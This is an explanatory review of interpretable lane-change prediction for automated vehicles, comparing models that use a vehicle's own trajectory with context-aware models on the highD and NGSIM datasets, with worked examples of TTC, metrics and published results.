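# Interpretable lane-change prediction for automated driving: a vehicle's own trajectory versus the surrounding scene

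## The prediction task, its data and its measures

Lane-change prediction means judging whether a vehicle will soon move into the lane on its left or right or stay in its own, based on its recent movement and sometimes that of the surrounding traffic. Automated vehicles need it mainly on motorways, which they will share with human drivers for a long time.

A car in the right-hand lane is closing on a slow truck, and an automated vehicle is travelling a little way behind the car in the next lane to the left. The car's driver can brake or pull out in front of the automated vehicle. In this example, the car is the target vehicle, whose next manoeuvre is to be predicted. The automated vehicle is the ego vehicle, which predicts that manoeuvre and must react to it. The truck is one of the surrounding vehicles, which are those ahead of, behind and beside the target in its own lane and the adjacent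 ones.

Manzour, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction*, staged almost exactly this scene in CARLA, a driving simulator. Without prediction, the ego vehicle did not account for the target until the target had entered its lane, and it started braking 0.97 s before they collided. With prediction, it responded about 3.5 s before the time of that collision, either by braking or by moving into a free third lane, and avoided a collision both ways. Peak deceleration in the three seconds before the time of that collision was 6.4 m/s² without prediction, 4.4 m/s² with early braking and 0.6 m/s² with the lane change.

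These figures come from one representative run out of three for each strategy, in a scene designed to be dangerous. The baseline is also very weak, since most human drivers would react to a car drifting towards the line well before it had crossed. The size of the gain therefore shouldn't be assumed to hold on real roads. But a car moving at 33 m/s (about 119 km/h) travels more than 80 m in the 2.5 extra seconds, and even a fraction of that time would be useful.

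### Classes, labels and time zero

Most researchers treat the task as classification with three classes: left lane change, lane keeping and right lane change. The model assigns a probability to each class and predicts the most probable one.

Training and testing such a model requires an agreed moment for the lane change, usually the crossing event. *From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving* (Manzour, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) defines this event as the instant when the target vehicle reaches the lane marking, sets it as time zero and counts backwards. *Prediction of Lane Change Intentions of Human Drivers* (De Cristofaro, Hofbaur and colleagues, 2025) uses the instant when the vehicle's centre passes over the line. For a car 1.8 m wide drifting sideways at 1 m/s, those two instants are 0.9 s apart, so "two seconds before the lane change" can mean different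 moments in different papers.

Other researchers count from the onset of lateral motion, the earlier moment when the target begins to move sideways. Asamoah, Kyem and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework*, report scores at 3, 2, 1 and 0 s before the manoeuvre begins. *An Intention-driven Lane Change Framework Considering Heterogeneous Dynamic Cooperation in Mixed-traffic Environment* (2025) locates the onset by searching back from the moment of greatest sideways speed until the sideways speed is below a small threshold.

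The choice of time zero strongly affects how hard the task is. In the two example sequences in Manzour and colleagues' causal study, the target is plainly moving sideways two seconds before the crossing in one and one second before it in the other. A model that gives the right answer at that point has recognised a manoeuvre already in progress, which is still useful to the ego vehicle but much easier than predicting the manoeuvre before the car begins to drift.

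The task can be either to recognise a lane change at a fixed time before the crossing, for example exactly two seconds, or to predict whether one will occur at any time within a prediction horizon, for example the next four seconds. Fixed times give tidy results, but De Cristofaro and colleagues point out that a network trained to recognise lane changes at one instant may fail to recognise them earlier or later. An ego vehicle cannot know that it is exactly two seconds from another vehicle's lane change, so the horizon version is closer to what it needs. De Cristofaro and colleagues therefore train on one- to three-second stretches of driving that end at a random time before the crossing, up to a maximum of three to six seconds.

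In *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty*, Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti (2026) label a frame at time t "left" if and only if a left change occurs between t and t + h, where h is the horizon. They apply the same rule to "right" and count every other frame as lane keeping. If h is 4 s and a car crosses the line to its left at second 10 of a recording, every frame from second 6 until the crossing is labelled "left". The frame just before second 6 is labelled "keep", even if nothing about the driver or the traffic has changed between the two. *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025) notes that a longer horizon gives earlier warning but fainter cues.

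The field calls this task "intention prediction", which is a little misleading. *Behavioral Intention Prediction in Driving Scenes* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes intention as a conscious, deliberate aim that precedes the behaviour. Nobody measured drivers' aims for the motorway recordings that lane-change researchers use, so researchers infer the "intention" label from what the vehicle did afterwards. That label can differ from what the driver intended. An earlier study, summarised in *Vehicle Lane Change Prediction based on Knowledge Graph Embeddings and Bayesian Inference* (Manzour, Ballardini and colleagues, 2023), concluded that most zigzag driving consists of lane changes that drivers started and then cancelled because of a vehicle in the next lane. If the car never crosses the line, the rule labels those drivers as lane keepers, and a model that correctly predicted their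 intention to change lanes is scored as wrong.

### Gap, time headway and time to collision

Three quantities describe how a target vehicle stands to the vehicle ahead of it (its leader):

- gap = distance from the target's front bumper to the leader's rear bumper
- time headway = gap ÷ target's speed
- time to collision (TTC) = gap ÷ (target's speed − leader's speed)

Time headway is the time the target would take to reach the leader's present position. Time to collision (TTC) is the time until the target and the leader would touch if neither changed speed. For a vehicle behind the target, the speed difference is the follower's speed minus the target's.

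Headway measures how closely the target vehicle follows the one ahead, and time to collision (TTC) measures how soon its driver will have to act. If the target travels at 33 m/s, 30 m behind a leader at 27 m/s, the headway is 30 ÷ 33, or about 0.9 s. The gap closes at 6 m/s, so the TTC is 30 ÷ 6 = 5 s. If the leader is instead a truck at 80 km/h (22.2 m/s), the headway is still 0.9 s, but the TTC drops to about 2.8 s. If both vehicles travel at 33 m/s, the headway is unchanged and there is no finite TTC, because the gap is not closing. A negative TTC means that the vehicles are drawing apart. In German motorway data, Manzour and colleagues found that left lane changes were most common at a TTC of roughly 4 to 10 s to the vehicle ahead.

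TTC accounts only for motion along the road. In the CARLA experiment, the ego vehicle that moved over reached a TTC as low as 1.3 s, but Manzour and colleagues do not count this as a near miss because the formula ignores the sideways distance between the vehicles. TTC is also calculated from the gap and the two speeds, so a model that receives all of these gets some of its information twice. This does little harm to prediction but makes it harder to tell which input was responsible.

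### The recordings: highD and NGSIM

Much of the evidence on lane-change prediction comes from one dataset, which Krajewski, Bock and colleagues presented in *The highD Dataset* (2018). They flew a camera drone beside German motorways at six sites near Cologne in 2017 and 2018. Their 60 recordings total 16.5 hours at 25 frames a second, and each covers about 420 m of road. Software located every vehicle in every frame, with an average error below 3 cm in each direction. The dataset contains the paths of about 110,500 cars and trucks, with their speeds, accelerations, lane numbers and the identities of neighbouring vehicles. From the air, vehicles do not hide one another, and drivers hardly notice the drone, so they behave normally.

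The limits of highD are worth keeping in mind, because most published scores inherit them:

- Krajewski and colleagues flew only in sunny, windless weather between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m.
- The traffic is mostly fast. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021), which extracts test scenarios from highD, notes a shortage of the slow traffic, up to 60 km/h, that the UN regulation on automated lane keeping then covered.
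- Lane changes are rare, at about one for every ten vehicles. Of some 11,000 in the data, only 5,600 take place completely within view.
- The median vehicle is in view for 13.6 s.

The 420 m length of the recorded road limits how many lane changes can be used with long horizons. De Cristofaro and colleagues can use a lane change only if the recording contains enough driving before it to fill both the observation window and the horizon. They have 9,517 usable lane changes with a 1 s window and a 3 s horizon, but only 3,835 with a 3 s window and a 6 s horizon. A car at 33 m/s covers nearly 300 m in those nine seconds, so the remaining lane changes presumably lean towards slower vehicles and towards changes near the far end of the recorded road.

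Krajewski and colleagues smoothed each path using all of its detections, including later ones, so the sideways speed stored for a given frame may partly reflect what the vehicle did next. The ego vehicle on a real road has only past data, and trucks can block its sensors' view. The smoothing makes the models' results look better than they should, though probably only slightly.

The older alternative is NGSIM (Next Generation Simulation), a US Department of Transportation programme that filmed traffic from tall buildings in 2005 and 2006. Its two motorway sites are Interstate 80 in Emeryville and US Highway 101 in Los Angeles. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *US Highway 101 Dataset* (2007), eight cameras on a 36-storey building filmed 640 m of Highway 101, and the data give every vehicle's position each tenth of a second. The data cover 45 minutes of one June morning, from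 7:50 to 8:35, as the rush hour built up.

Traffic in NGSIM is very different from that in highD. Krajewski and colleagues count 0.45 lane changes per vehicle in NGSIM against 0.10 in highD, and 3% trucks against 23%. No vehicle in NGSIM has an average speed above 75 km/h. The raw data also contain false collisions and physically impossible accelerations, and Krajewski and colleagues advise against using them without cleaning. Cleaning can leave few examples. *An Intention-driven Lane Change Framework* kept only vehicles with exactly one lane change and at least ten seconds of driving on either side of it, which left 307 episodes from the Interstate 80 data. Researchers still use NGSIM in 2026, but scores on its congested Californian traffic are not directly comparable with scores on highD's free-flowing German traffic.

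### Precision, recall, F1 and balanced accuracy

Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, is a poor measure of lane-change prediction because most vehicles stay in their lane most of the time. Suppose a test contains 1,000 moments, of which 900 are lane keeping, 50 precede a left change and 50 precede a right change. A model that always predicts "keep" is 90% accurate but misses all 100 lane changes.

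The standard remedy is to score each class separately. For left changes:

- Precision is the share of left-change predictions that turned out to be correct. Low precision means false alarms, and for the ego vehicle false alarms mean needless braking.
- Recall is the share of actual left changes that the model predicted. Low recall means that cars pull out without warning.
- The F1-score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It is low whenever either of them is low.

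Macro F1 is the mean of the F1-scores for the three classes, and balanced accuracy is the mean of their recall values. The always-keep model has a recall of 100% for lane keeping and zero for both kinds of change, so its balanced accuracy is 33%. Its macro F1 is 32%.

A better model might catch 45 of the 50 left changes but also output "left" for 45 of the 900 lane-keeping moments. Its recall for left changes would be 90%. It would raise a false alarm in only 5% of lane-keeping moments, but half of its left-change predictions would be wrong, giving a precision of 50% and an F1 of 64%. Precision therefore depends on how common each class is in the test set, and a test set with artificially equal classes makes precision look better than it would be on the road.

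### What goes in, and whether anyone can follow it

Lane-change predictors differ in their input and their transparency, two properties that are easy to confuse. A trajectory-only model uses only the target vehicle's own position, speed and acceleration, whereas a context-aware model also uses surrounding vehicles, lane layout, traffic density or other features of the scene. In an interpretable model, a person can follow and check the steps from input to output. An opaque model allows at most a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the prediction. Interpretable and opaque versions exist of both trajectory-only and context-aware models.

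| | Trajectory-only | Context-aware |
|---|---|---|
| **Interpretable** | Threshold on lateral speed | Gap rule |
| **Opaque** | Recurrent network on positions | Transformer fed with neighbours |

The simplest predictor is a lateral-speed threshold. Kılınç and colleagues use one as a baseline, predicting a lane change when the target's lateral speed reaches a set value. A gap rule is nearly as simple, and both can be checked by hand, but the gap rule needs data on the neighbouring vehicles. It predicts a lane change when the gaps ahead of and behind the target meet fixed conditions.

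In 2020, Laimona and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which are opaque models, using only the target's position in 10 to 50 successive video frames. A recurrent network processes the frames in order and keeps a running summary in numbers that have no plain meaning. De Cristofaro and colleagues tested a transformer, another opaque neural network, which weighs all the moments in the observation window against one another. Its input for each frame is 36 numbers, four for the target and four for each of up to eight neighbours. At 25 frames a second, a three-second window contains 2,700 numbers, from which the network computes three probabilities.

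Transparency is a matter of degree. A person could check each comparison in a large collection of decision trees, but could never hold them all in mind together.

The literature often confuses whether a model is interpretable with what inputs it uses. A model is hard to follow because of the computation between its input and output. The lateral-speed threshold, for example, takes a numerical input and is still easy to follow. Manzour and colleagues, however, write in their 2023 paper that numerical inputs make earlier models act like a black box, and they offer verbal categories such as "high risk" instead. The confusion matters when results are compared. If an interpretable context-aware model beats an opaque trajectory-only one, we can't tell from the score alone which of the two differences was responsible. A cleaner test changes one thing at a time. Kılınç and colleagues change only the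 inputs, running the same models first on four measurements of the target's own motion and then on sets of 16, 20 and 28 features that add the surrounding vehicles.

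## Predicting from the vehicle's own motion

A trajectory-only model can work with just one other vehicle in view. The ego vehicle tracks this target, measures its motion along and across the road, and uses those few measurements to predict whether it will change lanes. It can apply a threshold to lateral speed, use a classifier trained on examples of vehicle motion, or extrapolate the target's path and check which lane it ends in. These methods require little computation, but none has any information about why a driver might want to change lanes.

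### A threshold on lateral speed

The threshold method uses only the target's lateral speed. It predicts "left" if the leftward speed exceeds a set value, "right" if the rightward speed does, and "keep" otherwise. This requires a couple of comparisons per frame, and anyone with a log of the lateral speed can check every output by hand.

A threshold for lateral speed is hard to choose because drivers wander within their lanes, so a low threshold causes false alarms and a high one gives late warnings. Published values differ by a factor of two. *Why Studying Cut-ins?* (2024) marks the start of a lane change at a lateral speed of 0.15 m/s, observed over one second. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) uses a peak of at least 0.3 m/s as one of eight conditions for a cut-in (a lane change into the space just ahead of another vehicle). Manzour and colleagues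 (2023) derive the limits from the data and count a vehicle as moving straight if its lateral speed is within two standard deviations of the mean. If the lateral speeds of lane keepers follow a normal distribution, about 5% of lane-keeping moments fall outside such limits. With 900 lane-keeping moments and 100 that precede a lane change, there would be about 45 false alarms and at most 100 correct warnings.

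Some lane changes are so gradual that they stay below any reasonable speed threshold from start to finish, so *Real-World Scenario Mining for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (2020) adds a minimum sideways movement to its threshold. Researchers mostly use these rules to find lane changes in recordings, where they can see the whole path. On the road, a rule that requires a speed to last one second can't identify a lane change until that second has passed.

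UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, includes a threshold on lateral position that works in much the same way. The regulation describes two model drivers as benchmarks for whether a careful human could have prevented a crash. The first begins to perceive a cut-in when the other car is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane, and brakes 1.15 s later if the TTC is then under 2 s. In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) ran both model drivers on 38 real near-crashes from a US driving study in which a slower car had cut in. The first model driver reacted in 34 of them. It braked later than the human in 27, with a median delay of 0.5 s across the 34, and crashed in three.

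A fixed threshold with a fixed delay performs worst in the most abrupt cut-ins. A car 1.8 m wide in the centre of a 3.6 m lane has 0.9 m between its side and the marking. If it drifts at 0.3 m/s, the model driver brakes after 2.4 s, while the car is still 0.18 m inside its lane. At 1 m/s, the model driver brakes after about 1.5 s, when the car is already 0.6 m over the marking. Consistent with this, Olleja and colleagues found relatively high lateral speeds in the three crashes. The human drivers' perfect record reflects how the events were chosen, since a near-crash by definition ends without a crash.

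### Classifiers trained on the target's motion

A classifier replaces the hand-set value with a boundary learned from labelled examples. One typical set of inputs, which Benterki and colleagues used in 2019, has eight numbers:

- speed along and across the road
- acceleration along and across the road
- distance to the left and right lane markings
- yaw angle (the direction in which the car points relative to the road) and yaw rate (how fast that angle changes)

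The distances require a view of the lane markings but not of other vehicles.

Benterki and colleagues trained two kinds of model on these inputs. A support vector machine treats each moment as a point in a space with one dimension per measurement. Training finds the boundary that separates the examples of one class from the others with the widest margin. A new point x then gets the score

y(x) = w · φ(x) + b

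where w and b fix the position of the boundary, and φ maps the measurements into a space with more dimensions, so that a flat boundary there can stand for a curved one in the original space. With three classes, a common approach is to train one boundary for each class against the rest and choose the class with the highest score.

The other kind is a small neural network. It multiplies the inputs by weights, adds them up, applies a simple curved function to each sum, and repeats these steps on the results. With eight inputs, four intermediate units and three outputs, it has only 51 adjustable numbers.

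Both need little computation, but neither is as easy to check as a threshold, and the difficulty depends largely on the number of inputs. *Prediction of Highway Lane Changes Based on Prototype Trajectories* (2019) reduces the target's state to two inputs, its offset from the lane centre and its lateral speed. An engineer can plot every combination of two inputs on one chart and see where a classifier's output changes. With eight inputs, the engineer can still vary them one at a time and check that the output moves in a sensible direction, but cannot see the whole decision boundary.

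The inputs also need some care. Yuan (2023), in *A Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Methods for Lane Change Intention Recognition*, computes speed at frame t from drone video as

v(t) = [s(t + n) − s(t − n)] ÷ 2nT

where s is the position and T the time between frames, 1/30 s. Yuan takes the median of the results for n = 1 to 8. This gives a steady estimate but, like the smoothing in highD, it relies on later positions, here up to 0.27 s after the moment in question.

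Woo, Ji and colleagues (2017) tested a classifier of this kind in *Lane-Change Detection Based on Vehicle-Trajectory Prediction*. They rebuilt a support vector machine from 2005 that uses the variance of the target's lateral position over a short window, and ran it on 523 lane changes from the NGSIM recordings of Interstate 80. Precision was 80.0% and recall 81.1%, and the warning came an average of 1.33 s before the crossing. Woo and colleagues suggest that it missed some slow lane changes because the variance stays small when a car drifts slowly. The speed threshold can also miss slow lane changes.

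### Extrapolating the path first

Path-first methods take in the target's recent positions and speeds, predict where it will be over the next few seconds, and derive the manoeuvre from that path. In the simplest version, the lateral speed stays constant. A target at distance d from the marking that drifts towards it at speed v will reach it after d ÷ v seconds. The prediction is a lane change if that time is shorter than the horizon h, or in other words if

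v > d ÷ h

The simplest path-first method is a lateral-speed threshold that falls as the car nears the lane marking. With a horizon of 3 s, the threshold is 0.3 m/s at 0.9 m from the marking and 0.1 m/s at 0.3 m. The calculation is trivial, and the prediction is easy to check because a few seconds later the ego vehicle can compare the predicted path with the real one and measure the error in metres, whether or not the target changed lanes.

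The threshold also falls as the horizon gets longer. At 6 s it is only 0.15 m/s for a car in the centre of its lane, and ordinary wandering starts to count as a lane change. The second model driver in Regulation 157 extrapolates paths, and the results in the test by Olleja and colleagues fit this pattern. It braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 near-crashes, by more than 2 s in five of them, and never crashed. But in one event it braked for a car two lanes away, and an earlier study on highD found that it often reacted to cars that never crossed the marking. (Both model drivers also use the gap and closing speed to the ego vehicle, so they are not pure trajectory-only models.)

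### The same path on two different roads

Manzour and colleagues (2023) argue that predicting the path first is not enough, because it ignores the scene and the state of the surrounding vehicles. This objection applies equally to thresholds and kinematic classifiers.

Suppose two cars have each driven at a steady 32 m/s in the centre of the right-hand lane for the past three seconds. The first is 60 m behind a truck moving at 24 m/s, so its TTC is 7.5 s. The second has an empty road ahead. A trajectory-only model receives the same input for both cars, so its output must be the same for both, regardless of the size of the network or the amount of training data.

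The best such a model can do is to average over the scenes in which that path occurs:

P(left | path) = Σ P(left | path, scene) × P(scene | path)

If one in ten cars with this path is closing on a slower vehicle, and 40% of those change lanes within the prediction horizon compared with 2% of the rest, the ideal trajectory-only output is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 2% = 5.8% for every car. This is correct on average, but it is about a seventh of the true probability for cars closing on a slower vehicle and nearly three times the true probability for the rest.

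These percentages are invented, but the contrast between the two situations is real. In *Predicting highway lane-changing maneuvers*, Khelfa, Ba and Tordeux (2022) analyzed cars on two-lane carriageways in the highD dataset. Two seconds before crossing into the left lane, overtaking cars were closing on the vehicle ahead at an average of 6.4 m/s, compared with less than 1 m/s for cars that kept their lane.

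In practice, two such paths rarely stay identical for long. The driver behind the truck may slow down or speed up to fit into a gap, and either change appears in the car's trajectory. A trajectory-only model can therefore capture some information about the scene indirectly, but only after the driver has reacted to it.

The same problem arises after a car has begun to drift. If two cars move left in the same way but only one has a free lane beside it, the other driver may well pull back. Woo and colleagues assume, without giving a count, that most zigzag driving consists of such abandoned lane changes, but their experiment offers some support.

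Their own method starts with a support vector machine that uses the target's distance from the line between the lanes, its lateral speed and a measure of how crowded the two lanes are. If the output is "changing", the method plots a path into the next lane and moves the neighbouring vehicles forward at constant speed for two seconds. If the plotted path leads to a collision, the method replaces it with one that stays in the lane and classifies again. This check cut false alarms from 36 to 17, and the method still detected all 523 lane changes. One would expect such a drop if many of the false alarms were abandoned lane changes. Yuan also suspects that some of the false alarms in the 2023 comparison were failed lane changes that the models had recognised correctly.

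Woo and colleagues' method predicts a path, but it also uses the neighbouring vehicles. The weakness that Manzour and colleagues describe therefore comes from leaving those vehicles out of the inputs, and a method that predicts a path first can include them.

### Detecting a lane change and anticipating one

A model can detect a lane change already under way or anticipate one before it begins. Kılınç and colleagues define anticipation as inferring the driver's intention before the physical manoeuvre starts. Scores reported by time before the vehicle crosses the lane line combine detection and anticipation.

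A car starts to move sideways an estimated 1.0 to 2.5 s before the crossing, depending on how long the lane change takes and how the crossing is defined. Woo and colleagues cite earlier measurements that put a whole lane change at 3 to 5 s. If the sideways movement is smooth and symmetrical, the centre of the car passes over the line halfway through, 1.5 to 2.5 s after onset. The side of the car reaches the marking sooner. In the example above, the car has then covered a quarter of its 3.6 m sideways movement. If the movement follows a cosine curve, this happens a third of the way through the lane change, 1.0 to 1.7 s after onset. The car is therefore already moving sideways for between a third and five-sixths of a 3 s horizon.

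Methods that use the target's own motion have the lead times one would expect from detectors that respond soon after the car starts to move. The variance-based classifier gave 1.33 s. Shou, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Term Prediction of Lane Change Maneuver Through a Multilayer Perceptron*, cite another support vector machine, based on lateral position and steering angle, that averaged 1.3 s. The scoring can also hide early predictions. Woo and colleagues count any warning 5 s or more before the crossing as a false alarm, even if the driver does then change lanes.

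Longer horizons include a larger share of moments before onset, so accuracy drops. With a one-second observation window, the transformer of De Cristofaro and colleagues was 96.2% accurate at a 3 s horizon and 85.2% at 6 s. Its examples end at random times before the crossing. By the estimate above, 50 to 83% of the lane-change examples ended after onset at the 3 s horizon, compared with 25 to 42% at 6 s. The transformer also had data on neighbouring vehicles, so a trajectory-only model would probably have lost more accuracy.

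### A test before the car moves sideways

In their 2026 causal study, Manzour and colleagues tried to separate the two tasks. They moved time zero from the crossing event to the moment before the target develops lateral motion, and trained their model on the preceding five seconds. They estimated how much the predicted probabilities change when one input is set to a different value. The effects of lateral speed and lateral acceleration were around 0.4–0.6 with time zero at the crossing, but fell to 0.07–0.09 when it was moved to before the lateral motion began.

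Manzour and colleagues then removed both inputs and retrained the model. The table compares its macro F1, in per cent, with that of the original model.

| Seconds before time zero | Time zero at crossing | Time zero before onset, all inputs | Time zero before onset, no lateral speed or acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 96.3 | 78.5 | 78.1 |
| 1–2 | 96.0 | 78.1 | 79.2 |
| 2–3 | 95.4 | 77.9 | 77.9 |
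| 3–4 | 89.3 | 78.3 | 77.9 |
| 4–5 | 80.9 | 78.0 | 76.9 |

Removing the two inputs barely changes macro F1. It falls from 78.5% to 78.1% in the last second before onset and rises by 1.1 points in the second before that, which suggests that differences of about a point are noise. The largest loss, 2.6 points, comes six to seven seconds before onset.

The result follows partly from the design. Before a car begins to move sideways, its lateral speed is close to zero whatever the driver intends, so a model can learn little from it. The model also receives lateral speed as a verbal category, such as "centred" or "moving right", which hides any small drift within a category.

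The 78% can't be credited to the scene alone, because only the two lateral inputs were removed. The model still had the target's longitudinal speed and acceleration, along with its lane, the speed limit and the surrounding vehicles. Testing a model with only the target's own motion before onset would show how much of the 78% the scene accounts for, but Manzour and colleagues do not report such a test.

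The test shows that a model can do much better than chance before the car starts to drift, and better still afterwards. The original model's score stays above 95% up to three seconds before the crossing, then falls to 80.9% at four to five seconds, close to the level before drift begins. This suggests that many drivers in highD start to drift about three seconds before the crossing, earlier than the estimate from lane-change durations implies. If so, a score over a 3 s horizon on highD mostly measures how well a model detects lane changes that have already begun.

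### When own motion is enough

The target's own motion is the best cue available close to the crossing. Manzour and colleagues ranked the inputs of their original model by effect, and lateral motion came first. Changing lateral speed from "centred" to "moving right" raised the probability of a lane change by 0.50, only slightly more than the 0.45 from changing the TTC to the vehicle ahead from "diverging fast" to "critical". Shou and colleagues cite an earlier ranking, based on testing each input separately, in which lateral speed, lateral offset and longitudinal speed were among the most important.

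Predicting from a vehicle's own motion also works whatever the driver's reason for leaving the lane. A driver who is heading for an exit or looking at a phone may leave the lane with no slow vehicle ahead, but the sideways movement looks much the same as if there were one. The ego vehicle also needs to see only the target. The vehicle in front of the target often explains a lane change, but it is the one the target is most likely to hide from the ego vehicle's sensors.

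Leaving out lateral motion also has a drawback. Shou and colleagues built a predictor that uses the target vehicle's lane number and its gaps and speed differences to neighbouring vehicles, but no lateral measurements. On left lane changes from Interstate 80, it gave 8.05 s of warning on average but caught only 75% of them.

The rules for automated lane keeping require systems to detect cut-ins. In the copy of the regulation on the legal research site Lexploria, one condition of the cut-in rule is that the other vehicle's lateral movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s before a set reference point. Human drivers often react slightly before the other car crosses the lane marking. In the near-crashes that Olleja and colleagues studied, 63% of drivers braked while the other car was still entirely in its own lane, at a median distance of 0.23 m from the marking.

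## What the surrounding scene adds

A model that uses the surrounding scene can detect signs of a lane change before the target vehicle starts to drift. A driver about to overtake usually has a slow vehicle ahead and a gap to move into, and another vehicle's sensors can often detect both. The benefit varies a lot with the road and the prediction horizon, and some models perform worse with more inputs.

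### Turning a scene into numbers

Most models sort the surrounding vehicles into fixed positions. Kılınç and colleagues use eight: ahead of and behind the target in its own lane, and ahead, alongside and behind in each adjacent lane. For each position, they record the vehicle's distance from the target along the road and the difference in speed between the two. An empty position gets a distance of 250 m and a speed difference of zero. An occupancy flag (1 for occupied, 0 for empty) distinguishes an empty position from one whose vehicle is far away.

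Suppose the car from the opening example is travelling at 33 m/s in the right-hand lane. A truck 30 m ahead is doing 22 m/s, and the ego vehicle is 40 m behind in the left lane, doing 36 m/s. The scene then looks like this to the model:

| Position | Distance (m) | Speed relative to target (m/s) | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead, own lane (truck) | 30 | −11 | 1 |
| Behind, left lane (ego vehicle) | −40 | +3 | 1 |
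| Each of the other six | ±250 | 0 | 0 |

The three positions to the right of the car are empty because there is no lane there, but a free lane would produce the same numbers. None of the 28 features in this set gives the target's lane or the number of lanes, so a model that uses them can't distinguish a free lane from the verge. *Predicting Future Lane Changes of Other Highway Vehicles using RNN-based Deep Models* (Patel, Griffin and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem by adding the number of lanes to the left and right of each vehicle, taken from a detailed map. *Vehicle Behavior Prediction and Generalization Using Imbalanced Learning Techniques* (Westny, Frisk and Olofsson, 2021) uses a yes-or-no input for each side.

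Drone data can also make a position look empty when it isn't. In highD, a target 50 m from the end of the filmed stretch seems to have no leader even if a truck is 60 m ahead.

*Lane Change Intention Prediction of two distinct Populations using a Transformer* (2025) has a separate rule for ramps, where it counts a vehicle as a neighbour only if it is within 6 m sideways of the target vehicle. *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025) uses many more inputs. For highD, it derives 72 features from 27 raw variables and uses all 99 as inputs. For exiD, a set of drone recordings from German motorway entries and exits, it uses 104 inputs.

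Some inputs describe the road or the traffic as a whole. The causal model of Manzour and colleagues, for example, includes the speed limit. Traffic density is the number of vehicles per kilometre of lane, and a lane attraction score combines it with speed:

lane attraction = average speed in the lane ÷ density of the lane

If the left lane averages 120 km/h with 10 vehicles per kilometre, its score, speed divided by density, is 12. A right lane at 90 km/h with 15 vehicles per kilometre scores 6, so the left lane is rated twice as attractive. The score is undefined for an empty lane, whose density is zero, so it needs a cap there. It also fluctuates when the ego vehicle can see only a short stretch of road. If two vehicles are in view in a lane and another appears at the same speed, the score falls by a third.

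### Motive, opportunity and prohibition

A slow vehicle ahead is the most familiar reason for changing lanes. In the example, the car would hit the truck in less than 3 s. A faster adjacent lane or a vehicle close behind can also prompt a driver to change lanes.

A car's opportunity to change lanes depends on the space in the next lane. In the example, the left lane is clear ahead, and the ego vehicle is gaining on the car at only 3 m/s. The ego vehicle would take about 13 s to draw level, which gives the car plenty of time to pull out.

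Other inputs, such as a vehicle alongside, a missing lane or a solid line, rule out the lane change. A fast vehicle behind can also rule it out. For example, if the ego vehicle were gaining at 15 m/s, it would reach the car in 2.7 s, less than the 3 to 5 s a whole lane change takes.

One road feature can affect a lane change in more than one way. The end of a merging lane gives a driver a reason to move over and also makes it impossible to stay in the lane.

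When a driver has a strong motive to change lanes but no opportunity, the timing of the lane change is very hard to predict. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes*, filmed a busy merging section in Nanjing by drone for a year and recorded 50 crashes. They extracted 1,374 lane changes by drivers whose lane was blocked. In 79.4% of these, at least one gap opened in the next lane that the driver did not use, often because the vehicle behind the gap closed it. The figure was 21.7% for lane changes that drivers made by choice and 28.6% for lane changes out of the merging lane.

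The blocked drivers took 18.5 s on average to change lanes, compared with 10.9 s for changes by choice. They also started at walking pace, 1.3 m/s on average, so these durations are weak evidence about free-flowing traffic. But a model that used only motive would predict the direction of nearly all these lane changes and could still be wrong about the crossing time by many seconds.

### Adding neighbours to the same model

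In their comparison on highD, for horizons of 1 to 6 s, Kılınç and colleagues gave the same models four sets of inputs:

- 4 inputs: the target's speed and acceleration along and across the road
- 16 inputs: these four, plus distance and relative speed for six neighbours, leaving out the two alongside
- 20 inputs: the same, plus the two vehicles alongside
- 28 inputs: the same, plus eight occupancy flags

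They tested two kinds of model. A gradient boosting machine, or boosted-tree model, builds many small decision trees one after another, each reducing the errors left by those before it. A Gaussian mixture model describes the typical inputs for each manoeuvre as a few overlapping bell-shaped distributions, then compares how well each manoeuvre's distributions fit the current input.

For the boosted trees, adding data on neighbouring vehicles generally raised balanced accuracy, most clearly at long horizons. This fits the result of the test before onset. At a 1 s horizon, most cars that will change lanes are already drifting, so data on their neighbours adds little.

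Using more than 16 inputs did not improve the trees' accuracy and sometimes lowered it. The flags are largely redundant for this kind of model, because a tree can identify an empty position by checking whether the distance is 250 m. Kılınç and colleagues found that data on the vehicles alongside did little to separate the classes, even though these vehicles block a lane change completely.

The Gaussian mixture did better without any neighbours at every horizon. At 4 s, its balanced accuracy was 91.0% with four inputs and 89.8% with 16. Kılınç and colleagues put this down to the number of dimensions. Each cloud needs a centre and a table of how the inputs vary together, which for n inputs makes

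n + n(n + 1) ÷ 2

numbers to estimate. That is 14 numbers per cloud for 4 inputs, 152 for 16 and 434 for 28. The default values probably make things worse, because a bell-shaped cloud is a poor fit for a heap of identical entries at exactly 250 m.

The data on neighbouring vehicles contained useful information even for this model. When Kılınç and colleagues hid 40% of that data at random and left the hidden values out of the calculation, the mixture's balanced accuracy rose to 92.2%, higher than with no neighbour data.

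With 16 inputs, the boosted trees scored 94.3 to 94.5% at 4 s, more than three points above the mixture's 91.0% with four inputs. The trees also beat the mixture by about 4.5 points when both had the same 16 inputs, so the choice of model, rather than the information about neighbouring vehicles, could account for the whole difference.

These differences are small for a test of this size. Each evaluation averaged results over three random draws of about 480 moments, so the mixture's loss of 1.2 points amounts to about six moments per draw. The direction is more reliable than the size because it was the same at all six horizons.

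### Dense traffic and ramps

The gain looks larger in the congested traffic of NGSIM. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework* starts from a model that uses only the target's past motion and adds components one at a time. Adding the surrounding vehicles raised F1 from 61.8% to 67.7%, averaged over the three manoeuvres and two sites. The gain was between 5.1 and 6.8 points for each manoeuvre at each site, and was largest for left changes.

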